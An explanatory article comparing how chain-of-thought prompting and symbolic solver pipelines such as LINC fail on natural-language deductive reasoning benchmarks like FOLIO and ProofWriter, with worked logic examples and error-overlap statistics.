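# How chain-of-thought prompting and symbolic solvers fail differently in logical reasoning by language models

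## The task and the two methods

Deductive reasoning over text is the task of working out whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises when both are written in ordinary language. Researchers use it to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Two methods are common in the literature. In chain of thought (CoT), the model writes out its reasoning step by step in ordinary language before it answers. In symbolic offloading, the model only translates the problem into a formal language, and an external program called a solver does the deduction. The two methods can have similar average scores but fail on different problems.

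### Three labels

A problem has some premises and one conclusion, and the answer is one of three labels. True means that the conclusion follows from the premises, meaning it holds in every situation where all the premises hold. False means that the negation of the conclusion follows. Uncertain, which some benchmarks call Unknown, means that neither follows. A conclusion that merely lacks support is therefore Uncertain rather than False, however unlikely it would be in real life. True and False are the definite answers.

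These definitions use the open-world assumption, under which anything the premises neither state nor imply is unknown. Under the closed-world assumption it is false, so the third label is not needed. A traveller reasons this way when they assume that a train missing from the timetable does not run. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, built a benchmark in both versions. In the closed-world version, a statement without a proof counts as False if it is positive and True if it is negative.

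The choice between an open and a closed world can also change what the rules prove. One sample rule in *ProofWriter* is "If someone is young and not kind then they are big." If the only other premise is that Erin is young, "Erin is big" is Unknown in an open world, because Erin may or may not be kind. In a closed world, "Erin is kind" is false because nothing proves it, so the rule applies and "Erin is big" is True.

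A prompt may give the model little indication of whether the closed-world or open-world reading applies. The two ProofWriter prompts in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) both ask for "classical deductive reasoning" and differ only in the answers they permit. The closed-world prompt permits two answers, and the open-world prompt permits three. Classical deduction is open-world, so a model that followed the closed-world prompt literally would have no label for a question that the premises leave open.

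### First-order logic in four formulas

Most work on symbolic offloading uses first-order logic, a formal language that combines predicates about individuals with symbols for "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some". Four formulas show nearly all of the notation.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Ferry(marlin) | The Marlin is a ferry. |
| ∀x (Ferry(x) → CarriesCars(x)) | Every ferry carries cars. |
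| ∀x (CarriesCars(x) → ¬SailsAtNight(x)) | Nothing that carries cars sails at night. |
| ∃x (Trawler(x) ∧ SailsAtNight(x)) | Some trawler sails at night. |

The symbol ∀ means "for all", ∃ means "there is some", → means "if … then", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

Predicate names are there for human readers. A solver returns the same result if CarriesCars is replaced by P7 throughout, as Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*. This matters because a sentence can be translated into more than one formula. For their example, "Every student passed some exam," one translation treats exams as individuals and passing as a relation between a student and an exam. Another uses a single predicate, PassedSomeExam. Either works for the sentence alone, but the second is useless once another premise concerns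 a particular exam.

A model's translation is the set of formulas it writes for the premises and the conclusion. A translation is faithful if it means the same as the original sentences and adds or drops nothing.

### One problem, solved twice

Take these four premises:

1. Every ferry carries cars.
2. Nothing that carries cars sails at night.
3. The Marlin is a ferry.
4. The Heron is a trawler.

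The conclusion to judge is "The Marlin sails at night."

A chain of thought for this problem might run: "The Marlin is a ferry. Every ferry carries cars, so the Marlin carries cars. Nothing that carries cars sails at night, so the Marlin does not sail at night. The statement is false." The proof has two steps and does not use premise 4. Both steps use modus ponens: if every A is a B and this thing is an A, then it is a B. The model does everything from reading the sentences to choosing the label, and a short script only extracts the label from the last line.

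With symbolic offloading, the model stops after writing formulas. Premises 1 to 3 become the first three formulas, in a different order from the table above, premise 4 becomes Trawler(heron), and the conclusion becomes SailsAtNight(marlin). The solver then makes two attempts. A prover such as Prover9 works by contradiction, assuming the opposite of what it has to prove and looking for a conflict with the premises.

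On the first attempt, it has to prove SailsAtNight(marlin), so it assumes ¬SailsAtNight(marlin). From the premises it can derive CarriesCars(marlin) and then ¬SailsAtNight(marlin), which agrees with the assumption. The attempt fails because there is nothing new left to derive and no contradiction has appeared. On the second attempt, it has to prove the negation, so it assumes SailsAtNight(marlin). Premise 2 then implies that the Marlin carries no cars, and premise 1 implies that it is not a ferry, which contradicts premise 3. The second attempt succeeds, so the label is False.

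Other conclusions from the same premises give the other labels.

| Conclusion | Proof of the conclusion | Proof of its negation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Marlin carries cars. | found | none | True |
| The Marlin sails at night. | none | found | False |
| The Heron sails at night. | none | none | Uncertain |

The label is therefore Uncertain when both proof attempts fail. On the closed-world reading, the Heron's label would change to False. The table omits the case in which both proofs succeed. This happens only when the formulas contradict one another, since anything follows from a contradiction. A pipeline that stops at the first proof will then report True.

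### Where the methods come from

Wei, Wang and colleagues named chain-of-thought prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) credits Nye and colleagues with a forerunner called "scratchpads", in which a model writes down intermediate computations, mainly for running programs. Wei and colleagues put a few worked examples before a new question, eight for most of their arithmetic tests, each with a question, some reasoning and an answer. The method helped only in models of around 100 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). In two control tests on arithmetic problems, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, or wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both variants scored about the same as no reasoning, so the gain seems to depend on writing the steps in words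 before the answer. Examples later turned out to be optional. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to produce a chain of thought.

Researchers were trying to translate language into logic long before this, using hand-written rules and restricted forms of English. By 2023, a general-purpose language model could write the formulas after seeing a few examples, and three groups built systems that year that used this ability.

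Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *SatLM*, divided solving a problem into parsing the text, planning the steps and executing them. In a chain of thought, the model does all three. In an intermediate group of methods, the model parses the text and plans the steps by writing a program, for example in Python, and an interpreter executes it. In SatLM, the model only parses the text, stating what is given and what the question is, and the solver Z3 plans and executes the steps. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *LOGIC-LM*, matched four kinds of solver to five sets of problems. Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *LINC*, used only one prover, Prover9, and spent much of their paper comparing how the two methods fail.

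### The pipeline

In all three systems a problem passes through roughly the same stages: translate, parse, prove, report.

The translation prompt contains instructions, one or more solved examples and the new problem. Olausson and colleagues used eight examples from the training set of FOLIO, a benchmark described below, and had the model copy each sentence and write its formula underneath. An ordinary program then parses the output, picking out the formulas and converting them to the solver's input format.

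A syntax error, such as a missing bracket, makes the solver reject the formulas. The most common syntax error in LINC was using one symbol in two roles. In one case, the model wrote Summer(x) for one premise and then used Summer as the name of a thing that students love. The solver does not detect errors in meaning. If the model had reversed the implication in premise 2 of the ferry problem and written ∀x (SailsAtNight(x) → CarriesCars(x)), the solver would have accepted the formula, failed to prove whether the Marlin sails at night, and returned Uncertain.

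*A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs* (Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi, 2024) compares the three most widely used solvers for the proving stage. Prover9 takes formulas close to textbook notation and searches for a proof. Z3, from Microsoft, checks whether a set of constraints can all be true together. It proves a conclusion by showing that the premises and the negated conclusion cannot all be true. Z3 also handles numbers, but it requires a declared type for every variable. Pyke chains simple facts and rules. It has no built-in exclusive "either … or", so Lam and colleagues could not run it on FOLIO.

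In the last stage, a few fixed rules turn the solver's output into a label, but puzzles need more interpretation. When the solver returns a list of positions for three vehicles, for example, Logic-LM uses an interpreter, sometimes the language model itself, to turn the list into a sentence such as "the convertible is the oldest" and match it to an answer option.

Some translations fail to run. *Prove What You Can* (2026) defines the execution rate as the fraction of problems for which a method obtains an executable symbolic result. Execution accuracy is the share of correct answers among the translations that ran. How a system handles the failed translations has a large effect on its overall score. Lam and colleagues record no answer for them, *NL2LOGIC* (2026) mentions random guessing as one backup, and Logic-LM falls back on chain of thought.

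When Logic-LM was tested on FOLIO with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, nearly a fifth of the correct answers credited to the symbolic system came from chain of thought. Pan and colleagues report an execution rate of 79.9% on 204 problems, meaning that 163 translations ran. Execution accuracy was 80.4%, so 131 of those gave the right answer. Overall accuracy was 78.9%, or 161 right answers. The other 30 came from chain of thought, which was used on the 41 problems where the formulas had failed.

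The first of two common additions to the basic pipeline is a majority vote. Researchers draw several outputs from the model for the same problem, with some randomness, and take the most frequent label. Wei and colleagues mention this as an improvement to chain of thought, and it works for translations too. Olausson and colleagues drew ten samples for each method and broke ties in favour of the label that came up first. Voting also helps the symbolic method handle syntax errors, because samples that contain them drop out before the count. About 13% of GPT-4's translations contained such an error, but only 2% of its FOLIO problems ended without a label.

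The second addition is a retry. In Logic-LM, when the solver rejects a translation, the model gets back its formulas with the error message and some examples of common mistakes and their fixes. This repeats until the formulas run or the model reaches a fixed number of attempts. The retry addresses syntax errors, since a wrong formula that runs produces no error message. In SatLM, the Z3 solver can report not only errors and time-outs but also that the constraints contradict one another or allow more than one solution, and the system can then decline to answer.

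### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from a few benchmarks, which are collections of problems with an answer key.

FOLIO is the dataset that experts wrote (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022). Computer science students and researchers composed 487 short sets of premises with about 1,430 conclusions, and gave a formula for every sentence. They started 304 of the sets from random Wikipedia pages and filled in the other 183 from templates that chain syllogisms together. One set lists six kinds of wild turkey and rules out five of them for a turkey called Tom, so the conclusion that Tom belongs to the sixth kind is True. The conclusion that Joey is a wild turkey is Unknown, because no premise mentions Joey. College students who knew first-order logic answered 96% of the test problems correctly, and younger students without that background answered 62% correctly. The answer key has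 some faults, so Olausson and colleagues set aside 22 of 204 problems before their experiments.

A program generates ProofWriter's problems by filling English templates with facts and rules about people such as Charlie and Erin. The proofs are up to five steps deep. The sentences are easy, but the problems in the sample that Olausson and colleagues used had 18.8 premises on average, compared with 5.3 in FOLIO. They chose the open-world version of ProofWriter because its labels match FOLIO's.

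*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, whose problems are also generated by a program. Each problem describes a small hierarchy of kinds (cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals). One version uses invented words like "wompus" so that a model cannot rely on facts about animals learned in training. The proofs use only modus ponens, applied repeatedly. Lam and colleagues class the benchmark as closed-world because it offers only True and False as answers. The closed-world assumption hardly matters in practice, since each question is about the conclusion of an already generated proof or its negation, and so always has a definite answer.

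LogicBench tests one inference rule at a time. ZebraLogic consists of grid puzzles whose clues determine who lives in which house and with what pet or drink. Researchers still use the older datasets. For example, *Prove What You Can*, from November 2026, compares methods on FOLIO, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA.

Scores on such benchmarks are averages, so they don't show whether two methods fail on the same problems. In the LINC experiments, GPT-4 solved 75.3% of 182 FOLIO problems with chain of thought and 72.5% with Prover9, which is 45 errors against 50. Prover9 might have failed on all 45 of the problems that chain of thought got wrong, or on none of them, and the scores would be the same.

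## What logic predicts about each method's errors

Logic restricts the kinds of error that a solver can make, but not the kinds that chain of thought can make. A solver takes only valid steps, so if the answer key is right and the solver still returns a wrong label, the fault lies in the translation or in a search that stopped too early. Many translation faults can only change the label from True or False to Uncertain. Logic alone cannot show whether the 45 errors of chain of thought and the 50 of Prover9 fall on the same problems.

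### Faults that can only lose a proof

Classical deduction is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. If φ is provable from a set of premises Γ (written Γ ⊢ φ), and Δ contains everything in Γ, then Δ ⊢ φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* proves this by induction on the number of steps in the proof. Intuitively, a further premise can only rule out situations in which the original premises all hold, and the conclusion still holds in any that remain.

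Suppose a model translates the ferry problem but leaves out premise 3, "The Marlin is a ferry." The solver can no longer prove that the Marlin does not sail at night, so the label changes from False to Uncertain. It could not change to True. If the three remaining premises proved that the Marlin sails at night, then by monotonicity all four would prove it too, but the four premises are consistent and prove the opposite. Dropping a premise also cannot produce a label of True or False for a problem whose correct label is Uncertain, since any proof from the shorter list is also a proof from the full one.

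The same holds for a weakened premise, a formula that follows from the original sentence but leaves out part of its content. For example, "A or B" is weaker than "either A or B, but not both". If the original premises prove the weaker formula, and that formula helps prove a conclusion, then the original premises also prove the conclusion. Logicians call this rule Cut.

A third fault is to give one notion two names, such as Ferry in one formula and FerryBoat in another. The solver treats these as unrelated predicates. If we replace FerryBoat with Ferry throughout any proof it finds, every step remains valid, because validity doesn't depend on the names. The proof's premises and conclusion become those of the faithful translation, so anything provable from the translation with two names is also provable from the faithful one. Some conclusions may be lost, since some steps work only if the names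 match. *Classical Logic* proves a closely related result for the names of individuals. The argument also covers the predicate PassedSomeExam from the earlier example, which one can replace throughout a proof with the formula "there is an exam that x passed".

| Fault | Text | Formulas | Conclusion | Correct label | Solver's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped premise | Every ferry carries cars. The Marlin is a ferry. | Ferry(marlin) | The Marlin carries cars. | True | Uncertain |
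| Weakened premise | The Heron is either a ferry or a trawler, but not both. The Heron is a trawler. | Ferry(heron) ∨ Trawler(heron); Trawler(heron) | The Heron is a ferry. | False | Uncertain |
| Two names for one notion | Every ferry carries cars. The Marlin is a ferry. | ∀x (Ferry(x) → CarriesCars(x)); FerryBoat(marlin) | The Marlin carries cars. | True | Uncertain |

Models make these mistakes in practice. *Instruct, Not Answer* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2026) classifies the errors in translations by Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, including an exclusive "or" translated as an ordinary "or", one concept given two names, and general rules written without the symbol ∀. A rule without ∀ is about an unspecified x, so the solver never applies it to the Marlin or anything else.

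Sometimes the text leaves out a fact that the proof needs. Lam and colleagues give the premise "People like Mark love bbq" and ask whether Mark is human. Readers assume he is, but this is not among the premises, so a solver given a literal translation cannot prove it.

The guarantee covers only answers that come from the solver. If the solver rejects the formulas and the system then guesses or falls back on chain of thought, the result can be any label.

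### Faults that can create a proof

The guarantee fails when the translation contains more than the text does. It also fails when the conclusion changes.

| Fault | Text | Formulas | Conclusion | Correct label | Solver's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added premise | The Heron is a trawler. | Trawler(heron); ∀x (Trawler(x) → SailsAtNight(x)) | The Heron sails at night. | Uncertain | True |
| Strengthened premise | Every ferry with a ramp carries cars. The Tern is a ferry. | ∀x (Ferry(x) → CarriesCars(x)); Ferry(tern) | The Tern carries cars. | Uncertain | True |
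| One name for two notions | Everything that carries cars has a ramp. The Tern carries coal. | ∀x (Carries(x) → HasRamp(x)); Carries(tern) | The Tern has a ramp. | Uncertain | True |
| Altered conclusion | The Heron is a trawler. | Trawler(heron); conclusion: Trawler(heron) | The Heron is a trawler and sails at night. | Uncertain | True |
| Contradictory formulas | The Heron has a ramp for cars. It has no ramp for buses. | HasRamp(heron); ¬HasRamp(heron) | The Marlin sails at night. | Uncertain | True |

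In the second row, the model left out the condition "with a ramp", which made the formula stronger because a rule with fewer conditions applies to more things. Replacing an exclusive "or" with an ordinary one in the "if" part of a rule also makes the formula stronger. To tell which kind of fault a formula has, one must therefore check whether it follows from the sentence, rather than just count what is missing.

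If a translation only adds premises, any conclusion that was provable from the original premises is still provable. Its negation can also become provable only if the formulas now contradict one another. Added premises should therefore cause wrong answers mostly on problems whose correct label is Uncertain.

When the model replaces one premise with another, the answer can flip between True and False. In the previous section, the reversed rule, ∀x (SailsAtNight(x) → CarriesCars(x)), only made the solver miss a proof. Suppose the text also states that a boat called the Gull sails at night, and asks whether the Gull carries cars. By the original premise, nothing that carries cars sails at night, so the answer is False. With the reversed rule, the solver proves that the Gull carries cars and returns True.

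If the formula for the conclusion is weaker or stronger than the sentence it translates, only one of the answers True and False remains reliable. When the formula is weaker, as in the fourth row of the table, proving it does not establish the sentence, so True is unreliable. False is still reliable, because refuting the weaker claim also refutes the stronger one. When the formula is stronger, True is reliable but False is unreliable.

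Contradictory premises prove every sentence, even one about something they do not mention. Suppose the premises prove both θ and ¬θ. To prove any sentence ψ by contradiction, assume ¬ψ. The premises still prove θ and ¬θ, so the assumption leads to a contradiction, and ψ follows. A prover that works this way finds the conflict among the premises without using the assumption.

Contradictory premises in a translation are easy to detect if the system tries to prove both the conclusion and its negation. Lam and colleagues did this with Z3 and counted a problem as an error if both attempts succeeded. This result also narrows down the cause. Dropping a premise, weakening one or giving one thing two names cannot make consistent premises contradictory, because any resulting contradiction would already follow from the original. If the text is consistent, the model must have added a premise, strengthened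 one or given two things the same name.

### Missing facts in Prolog

All of this assumes classical logic. Prolog interpreters and some other solvers use negation as failure, a form of the closed-world assumption in which "not A" counts as true whenever the search for a proof of A fails. This reasoning is not monotonic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives the rule that something flies if it is a bird and not a penguin. Given only that Tweety is a bird, the program derives that Tweety flies. The derivation fails once the program is also given that Tweety is a penguin.

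A lost fact can therefore create a definite answer. If the text states that Tweety is both a bird and a penguin, and the model translates only the first, the program wrongly concludes that Tweety flies. A simple query can also go wrong:

- Text: Every ferry carries cars. The Marlin is a ferry.
- Program: the rule that every ferry carries cars, with no fact about the Marlin.

The correct label for "The Marlin carries cars" is True. Prolog finds no proof and answers no, which a closed-world system reports as False. With a classical solver, the label would have been Uncertain. If a program's rules contain no "not", losing a fact can cause a wrong no but never a wrong yes. Any benchmark without a third label has this problem, even with a classical prover, because the system must report "no proof" as one of the two available answers.

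### What a solver's "Uncertain" means

When both proof attempts fail, there may be no proof, or the solver may have stopped before finding one. The Prover9 manual (2009) lists different exit codes for these cases. Code 2 means the prover has no inferences left to make, which shows that no proof exists if the search was complete. Codes 3 and 4 mean it reached its memory or time limit. A system that checks only whether the prover found a proof treats all three codes alike.

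The clearest evidence that a conclusion does not follow is a countermodel, a situation in which the premises hold and the conclusion does not. For example, the conclusion "The Heron sails at night" from the ferry problem can be tested in a world that contains only the Marlin and the Heron. The Marlin is a ferry, carries cars and stays in port at night. The Heron is a trawler and carries no cars. All four premises hold whether or not the Heron sails at night, so there is a countermodel to the conclusion and another to its negation. The Prover9 manual recommends a companion program, Mace4, that searches for countermodels. By default, Mace4 starts with worlds of two individuals and then tries larger ones.

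Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that first-order logic has no general decision method, meaning no mechanical procedure that always determines whether a formula is provable (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*). A program can list all provable formulas one after another, but Norrish explains in *Logic and (In)Computability* that waiting for either a formula or its negation to appear doesn't always give an answer. For example, the formula "everything bears relation R to itself" is true if R means "is as old as" and false if R means "is older than". Neither the formula nor its negation is valid, so neither ever appears on the list. Problems whose correct label is Uncertain are of this kind, and a solver could run forever on some of them.

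Many benchmark problems are easier than the general case. Before 1936, logicians had found decision methods for several parts of first-order logic, including the part in which every predicate applies to one individual at a time. The ferry problem is of this kind. If a time limit ends the search, the effect is the same as dropping a premise: the solver may miss a proof, but it won't produce a false one. Under negation as failure, however, a system that treats a timeout as a failed search can return a wrong definite answer.

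### Errors in written reasoning

In a chain of thought, the model works from the original sentences, so it need not lose any meaning by translating them. It can recognise "ferry" and "ferry boat" as the same notion and supply the fact that Mark is human. But nothing checks its steps. An invalid step has the same effect as an added premise, since it introduces a sentence that the text does not support and that every later step can use. It can therefore lead to any label. From "Every ferry carries cars" and "The Gull carries cars", a model might infer that the Gull is a ferry and answer True where the correct label is Uncertain. A mistake with a negation could instead lead to False.

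A model may also fail to find a proof that exists, in which case it might answer Uncertain or guess. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on whether queries were provable from Prolog programs. The programs were already in a formal language, so the models didn't have to translate anything. As the proofs became longer, many of the models answered "unprovable" more often, although half of the queries were provable. On the longest problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of 100 provable queries, claiming that conditions were unsupported when they were present.

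Even a correct "unprovable" answer was often poorly founded. GPT-5.5 gave 84 such answers on the longest problems, but it identified the fact that was actually missing in only 34 of its reasoning summaries. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to analyse the summaries and checked a tenth by hand. Chain of thought can therefore err towards caution, much as a solver does when the translation loses information. But a solver can report an exhausted search or a countermodel, while a model's statement that there is no proof may mean only that it did not find one.

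### How errors accumulate

Suppose each step of a chain of thought is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* steps are correct is then *pⁿ*. The same formula applies to the sentences of a translation.

| Unit | Reliability of each | Number | Probability that all are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps | 95% | 5 | 77% |
| Reasoning steps | 95% | 15 | 46% |
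| Translated sentences | 98% | 5 | 90% |
| Translated sentences | 98% | 19 | 68% |

The FOLIO problems that Olausson and colleagues used have roughly five premises on average, and the ProofWriter problems have roughly 19. *n* is the number of reasoning steps for chain of thought and the number of sentences for symbolic offloading. With symbolic offloading, a longer proof only takes more computing time.

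A syntax error anywhere in the translation affects the answer, and an invented rule anywhere can create a false proof, but a dropped premise does harm only if the proof needs it. For example, a proof that applies modus ponens five times in a row needs six premises (one fact and five rules). If each premise has a 2% chance of being dropped and there are no other errors, the solver still finds that proof with a probability of 0.98⁶, or 89%, even when the problem has 19 premises.

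Errors tend to cluster, so the assumption of independence is unrealistic. Yu and colleagues found that 31% of the translations they examined for the ProverQA benchmark turned an exclusive "or" into an inclusive one. None of the ProofWriter translations did, because ProofWriter has no exclusive "or". Clustering makes flawless chains more common than the formula predicts. If every step is correct in half of the problems, and each step is 90% reliable in the other half, the average reliability is still 95%, but 60% of 15-step chains are flawless, compared with 46% under independence.

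Other effects make the formula's estimate too high. Each step may become harder as the text grows. Models may also be less reliable at a step within a proof than at the same step on its own. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) found that models often write proofs containing inferences that they reject when shown them separately. However, *pⁿ* is the probability of a flawless chain, so it can underestimate how often the answer is correct. With only three labels, faulty reasoning sometimes ends on the right one.

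### Predictions

The first prediction is that a solver pipeline that mostly loses information will err on open-world problems mainly by answering Uncertain when the correct answer is True or False. It should therefore have high precision (the share of its True and False answers that are correct) and low recall (the share of problems with a True or False key that it answers correctly). Chain of thought should make errors of every kind. The LINC results fit this prediction, with 93% precision and 60% recall for the solver, compared with 81% and 75% for chain of thought.

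The second prediction is that different problems will be hard for each method. A solver pipeline should do worse as the text gets longer and its sentences get harder to translate, but proof length should matter little unless the solver runs out of time. Chain of thought should do worse as proofs get longer, even if every sentence is simple.

The first prediction depends on how often each error occurs, which theory cannot show. Olausson and colleagues attribute their solver's high precision to translations that sometimes left information out but rarely added anything false. If a model often invented premises, the solver would derive wrong definite answers from them, and its precision could fall below that of chain of thought.

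## The same problems answered both ways

Checking whether chain of thought's 45 errors and Prover9's 50 fall on the same problems requires comparing the two methods' answers problem by problem. Olausson and colleagues did this in their work on LINC, using the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

### The experiment

Both methods gave GPT-4 the same eight worked examples and took the majority label from ten outputs. Chain of thought got 137 of the 182 FOLIO problems right and LINC got 132. The difference is not statistically significant, since a gap of five or more problems would appear by chance 58% of the time if the two methods were equally good (p = 0.58).

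Voting probably helped LINC more than it helped chain of thought. LINC's accuracy rose with the number of samples, while chain of thought showed no visible gain from voting on FOLIO. With a single output per problem, LINC would probably have been further behind.

Olausson and colleagues removed 22 problems beforehand, including eight for which Prover9, given FOLIO's own formulas, returned a different label from the answer key. For the remaining problems, FOLIO's formulas led to the label in the key. So whenever LINC got one wrong, GPT-4's formulas must have differed from FOLIO's in a way that changed the result, though GPT-4's were not always worse.

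On ProofWriter, GPT-4 reached 98.3% with LINC, about 26 points more than with chain of thought. Even StarCoder+, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, scored 10 points higher with LINC than GPT-4 did with chain of thought. GPT-4 with LINC missed fewer than 2% of these easily translated problems, so there were very few that only chain of thought could solve. FOLIO is therefore the main test of whether the two methods fail on different problems.

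### How LINC failed

Olausson and colleagues read through the wrong answers and described three types of failure for each method.

LINC's first type is missing background knowledge. One text says that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, that anyone who gains knowledge becomes smarter, and that Harry read the book "Walden". The conclusion is that Harry is smarter than before, and the key is True. GPT-4 translated the first rule as

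∀x ∀y (Person(x) ∧ Reads(x, y) ∧ Book(y) → Gains(x, Knowledge))

and the fact about Harry as Reads(Harry, Walden). To apply the rule, Prover9 also needs Person(Harry) and Book(Walden), and neither was among the formulas, so LINC answered Uncertain. The text never says that Harry is a person, because no reader needs to be told. It does say that "Walden" is a book, so in that case GPT-4 dropped something that was there.

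The second type is information lost through the choice of predicates. One text describes Heinrich Schmidt as a Nazi German politician, and the conclusion is that he was either German or Russian. GPT-4 used the predicate GermanPolitician for the premise and German for the conclusion, and Prover9 cannot infer from these formulas that a German politician is German. In another problem, the conclusion is that a cove in Antarctica is named after a place in Bulgaria. The text is about Barutin Cove, but in the formulas the word "cove" appears only in the name BarutinCove, which a solver treats as an arbitrary label. GPT-4 also used On for the cove's position on Snow Island and In for every other location, so the rule for chaining locations could not start from the cove.

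Both types lose information, and lost information turns a definite answer into Uncertain for the reasons in the previous section.

The third type is the syntax error, which usually comes from using one symbol in two roles, like Summer in the earlier example. After the vote, syntax errors left only three or four problems without any label. An appendix lists a fourth type, plain mistranslation, but GPT-4 made very few of these errors.

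### How chain of thought failed

In the first type of chain-of-thought failure, the answer doesn't match the reasoning before it. In one problem, the premises are that some mammals have teeth, that platypuses have none, that platypuses are mammals and that humans have teeth. The conclusion to evaluate is that platypuses are reptiles. The premises don't rule out a mammal being a reptile, so the correct label is Uncertain. GPT-4 correctly wrote that the premises contain no evidence for the conclusion, but then answered False. It did the same with "Space is a vampire", after correctly pointing out that not everything that sucks is a vampire. In both cases GPT-4 treated an unsupported statement as false, as under the closed-world assumption. Both statements are also false in real life, which may have contributed to the errors. LINC solved both problems.

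The second type of error is an invalid step. In one problem, international students in the US have either an F1 or a J1 visa, and those with an F1 visa need one of two work permits, CPT or OPT, if they want to work. Mike is an international student who needs CPT. GPT-4 concluded that Mike has an F1 visa. This is the fallacy of the converse, which infers A from "if A then B" and B. The premises don't rule out that a student with a J1 visa also needs CPT, so the correct label is Uncertain.

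The third type is a proof that the model does not find. Consider these premises:

1. If something can transport multiple passengers, it is not empty.
2. All airlines can transport multiple passengers.
3. All planes are empty.
4. All Boeing 707s are planes.
5. If Greyhound is not an airline, there are no Greyhound planes.

The answer key marks the conclusion "A Greyhound is a Boeing 707" as False. The proof starts by assuming that the conclusion is true. A Greyhound is then a plane, so it is empty, so it cannot transport multiple passengers, so it is not an airline. By premise 5, there are then no Greyhound planes, which contradicts the assumption. None of GPT-4's ten chains began by assuming the conclusion. One ended with the answer Uncertain after stating that no premise connects Greyhounds with Boeing 707s. Prover9 always works by contradiction, so this kind of proof poses no particular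 difficulty for it.

### Errors by label

LINC answered Uncertain on 57% of the problems and chain of thought on 41%. These percentages, and the precision and recall given earlier, are easier to interpret as counts. *Prove What You Can* uses the same 182 problems and reports that the key has 63 True, 54 False and 65 Uncertain labels. With those totals, the rounded percentages leave almost no freedom:

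| Answer | Chain of thought | LINC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct True or False | 88 | 70 |
| Correct Uncertain | 49 | 62 |
| Wrong True or False | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong Uncertain | 25 | 41 or 42 |
| No label | 0 | 3 or 4 |

More than four in five of LINC's errors are Uncertain answers to problems that have a definite answer, as one would expect when translations lose information. Only five of its definite answers were wrong.

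Chain of thought makes more varied errors than its lower precision (81% against LINC's 93%) suggests. In 16 cases GPT-4 gave a definite answer where the key is Uncertain, as with the platypus and the visa, and in 4 it answered True for False or the reverse. In the largest group, 25 cases, it answered Uncertain when a proof or refutation existed. More than half of chain of thought's errors therefore go in the same direction as LINC's. Uncertain was the least reliable answer from either method. It was right about two times in three with chain of thought and three times in five with LINC.

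### Do the errors fall on the same problems?

Olausson and colleagues also compared the two methods problem by problem. At least one method was wrong on 74 problems, and both were wrong on 21 of these. The paper splits the rest into groups of 24 and 29. Chain of thought made 45 errors in total, so the 24 must be the problems that only it missed (24 + 21 = 45), and the 29 must be those that only LINC missed. A significance test on 24 against 29 also reproduces the p-value of 0.58.

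| | LINC right | LINC wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought right | 108 | 29 | 137 |
| Chain of thought wrong | 24 | 21 | 45 |
| Total | 132 | 50 | 182 |

The researchers concluded that the methods are complementary and fail under distinct circumstances. Of the 74 problems that at least one method got wrong, 53 were answered correctly by the other, so always picking the better method for each problem would get 161 of the 182 right. But two methods with independent errors would also often fail on different problems, so the 53 should be compared with the number expected if the errors were independent.

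Chain of thought missed 45 of the 182 problems, or about 25%. If its errors were unrelated to LINC's, it should also have missed about 25% of the 50 problems that LINC missed:

50 × 45 / 182 ≈ 12

The actual number is 21. Unrelated errors would produce an overlap that large only about once in a thousand trials. LINC solved 79% of the problems that chain of thought solved, but only 53% of those that chain of thought missed. So in the raw data, problems that were hard for one method tended to be hard for the other.

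"Complementary" can mean that each method solves a fair number of problems that the other misses, which the table supports. It can also mean that each method is more likely to succeed when the other fails, but the table suggests that it is less likely to.

### The 21 shared misses

Olausson and colleagues examined the 21 problems that both methods missed and judged 16 of them ambiguous or faulty. Six depend on an unclear "either". Four of these have a sentence fragment as a premise, such as "Either Zaha Hadid's design style or Kelly Wearstler's design style", and the other two say that Ben is either from The Simpsons or funny. Another four require the reader to guess that a name belongs to an animal. In five, FOLIO's own formula for a premise is wrong, which makes the label wrong. In the last, the conclusion is about Barutin, but the writer probably meant Barutin Cove.

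Without these 16 problems, 166 remain. Chain of thought missed 29 of them and LINC missed 34. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 6 of the same problems (29 × 34 / 166), and they actually share 5. LINC now solves 83% of the problems that chain of thought missed and 79% of those it solved, which is about the same. This suggests that the errors are independent and that the extra shared misses in the full set came from flawed problems rather than hard ones.

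This result depends on which problems the researchers checked for faults, and they checked only the shared misses. Removing problems from that group alone is bound to make the overlap look smaller. Some of the 53 problems that only one method missed may be faulty too, and so may some that both got "right". If, hypothetically, 12 of the 24 problems missed only by chain of thought and 14 of the 29 missed only by LINC were also faulty, then without them chance would predict an overlap of between 2 and 3, and the actual overlap of 5 would again be higher.

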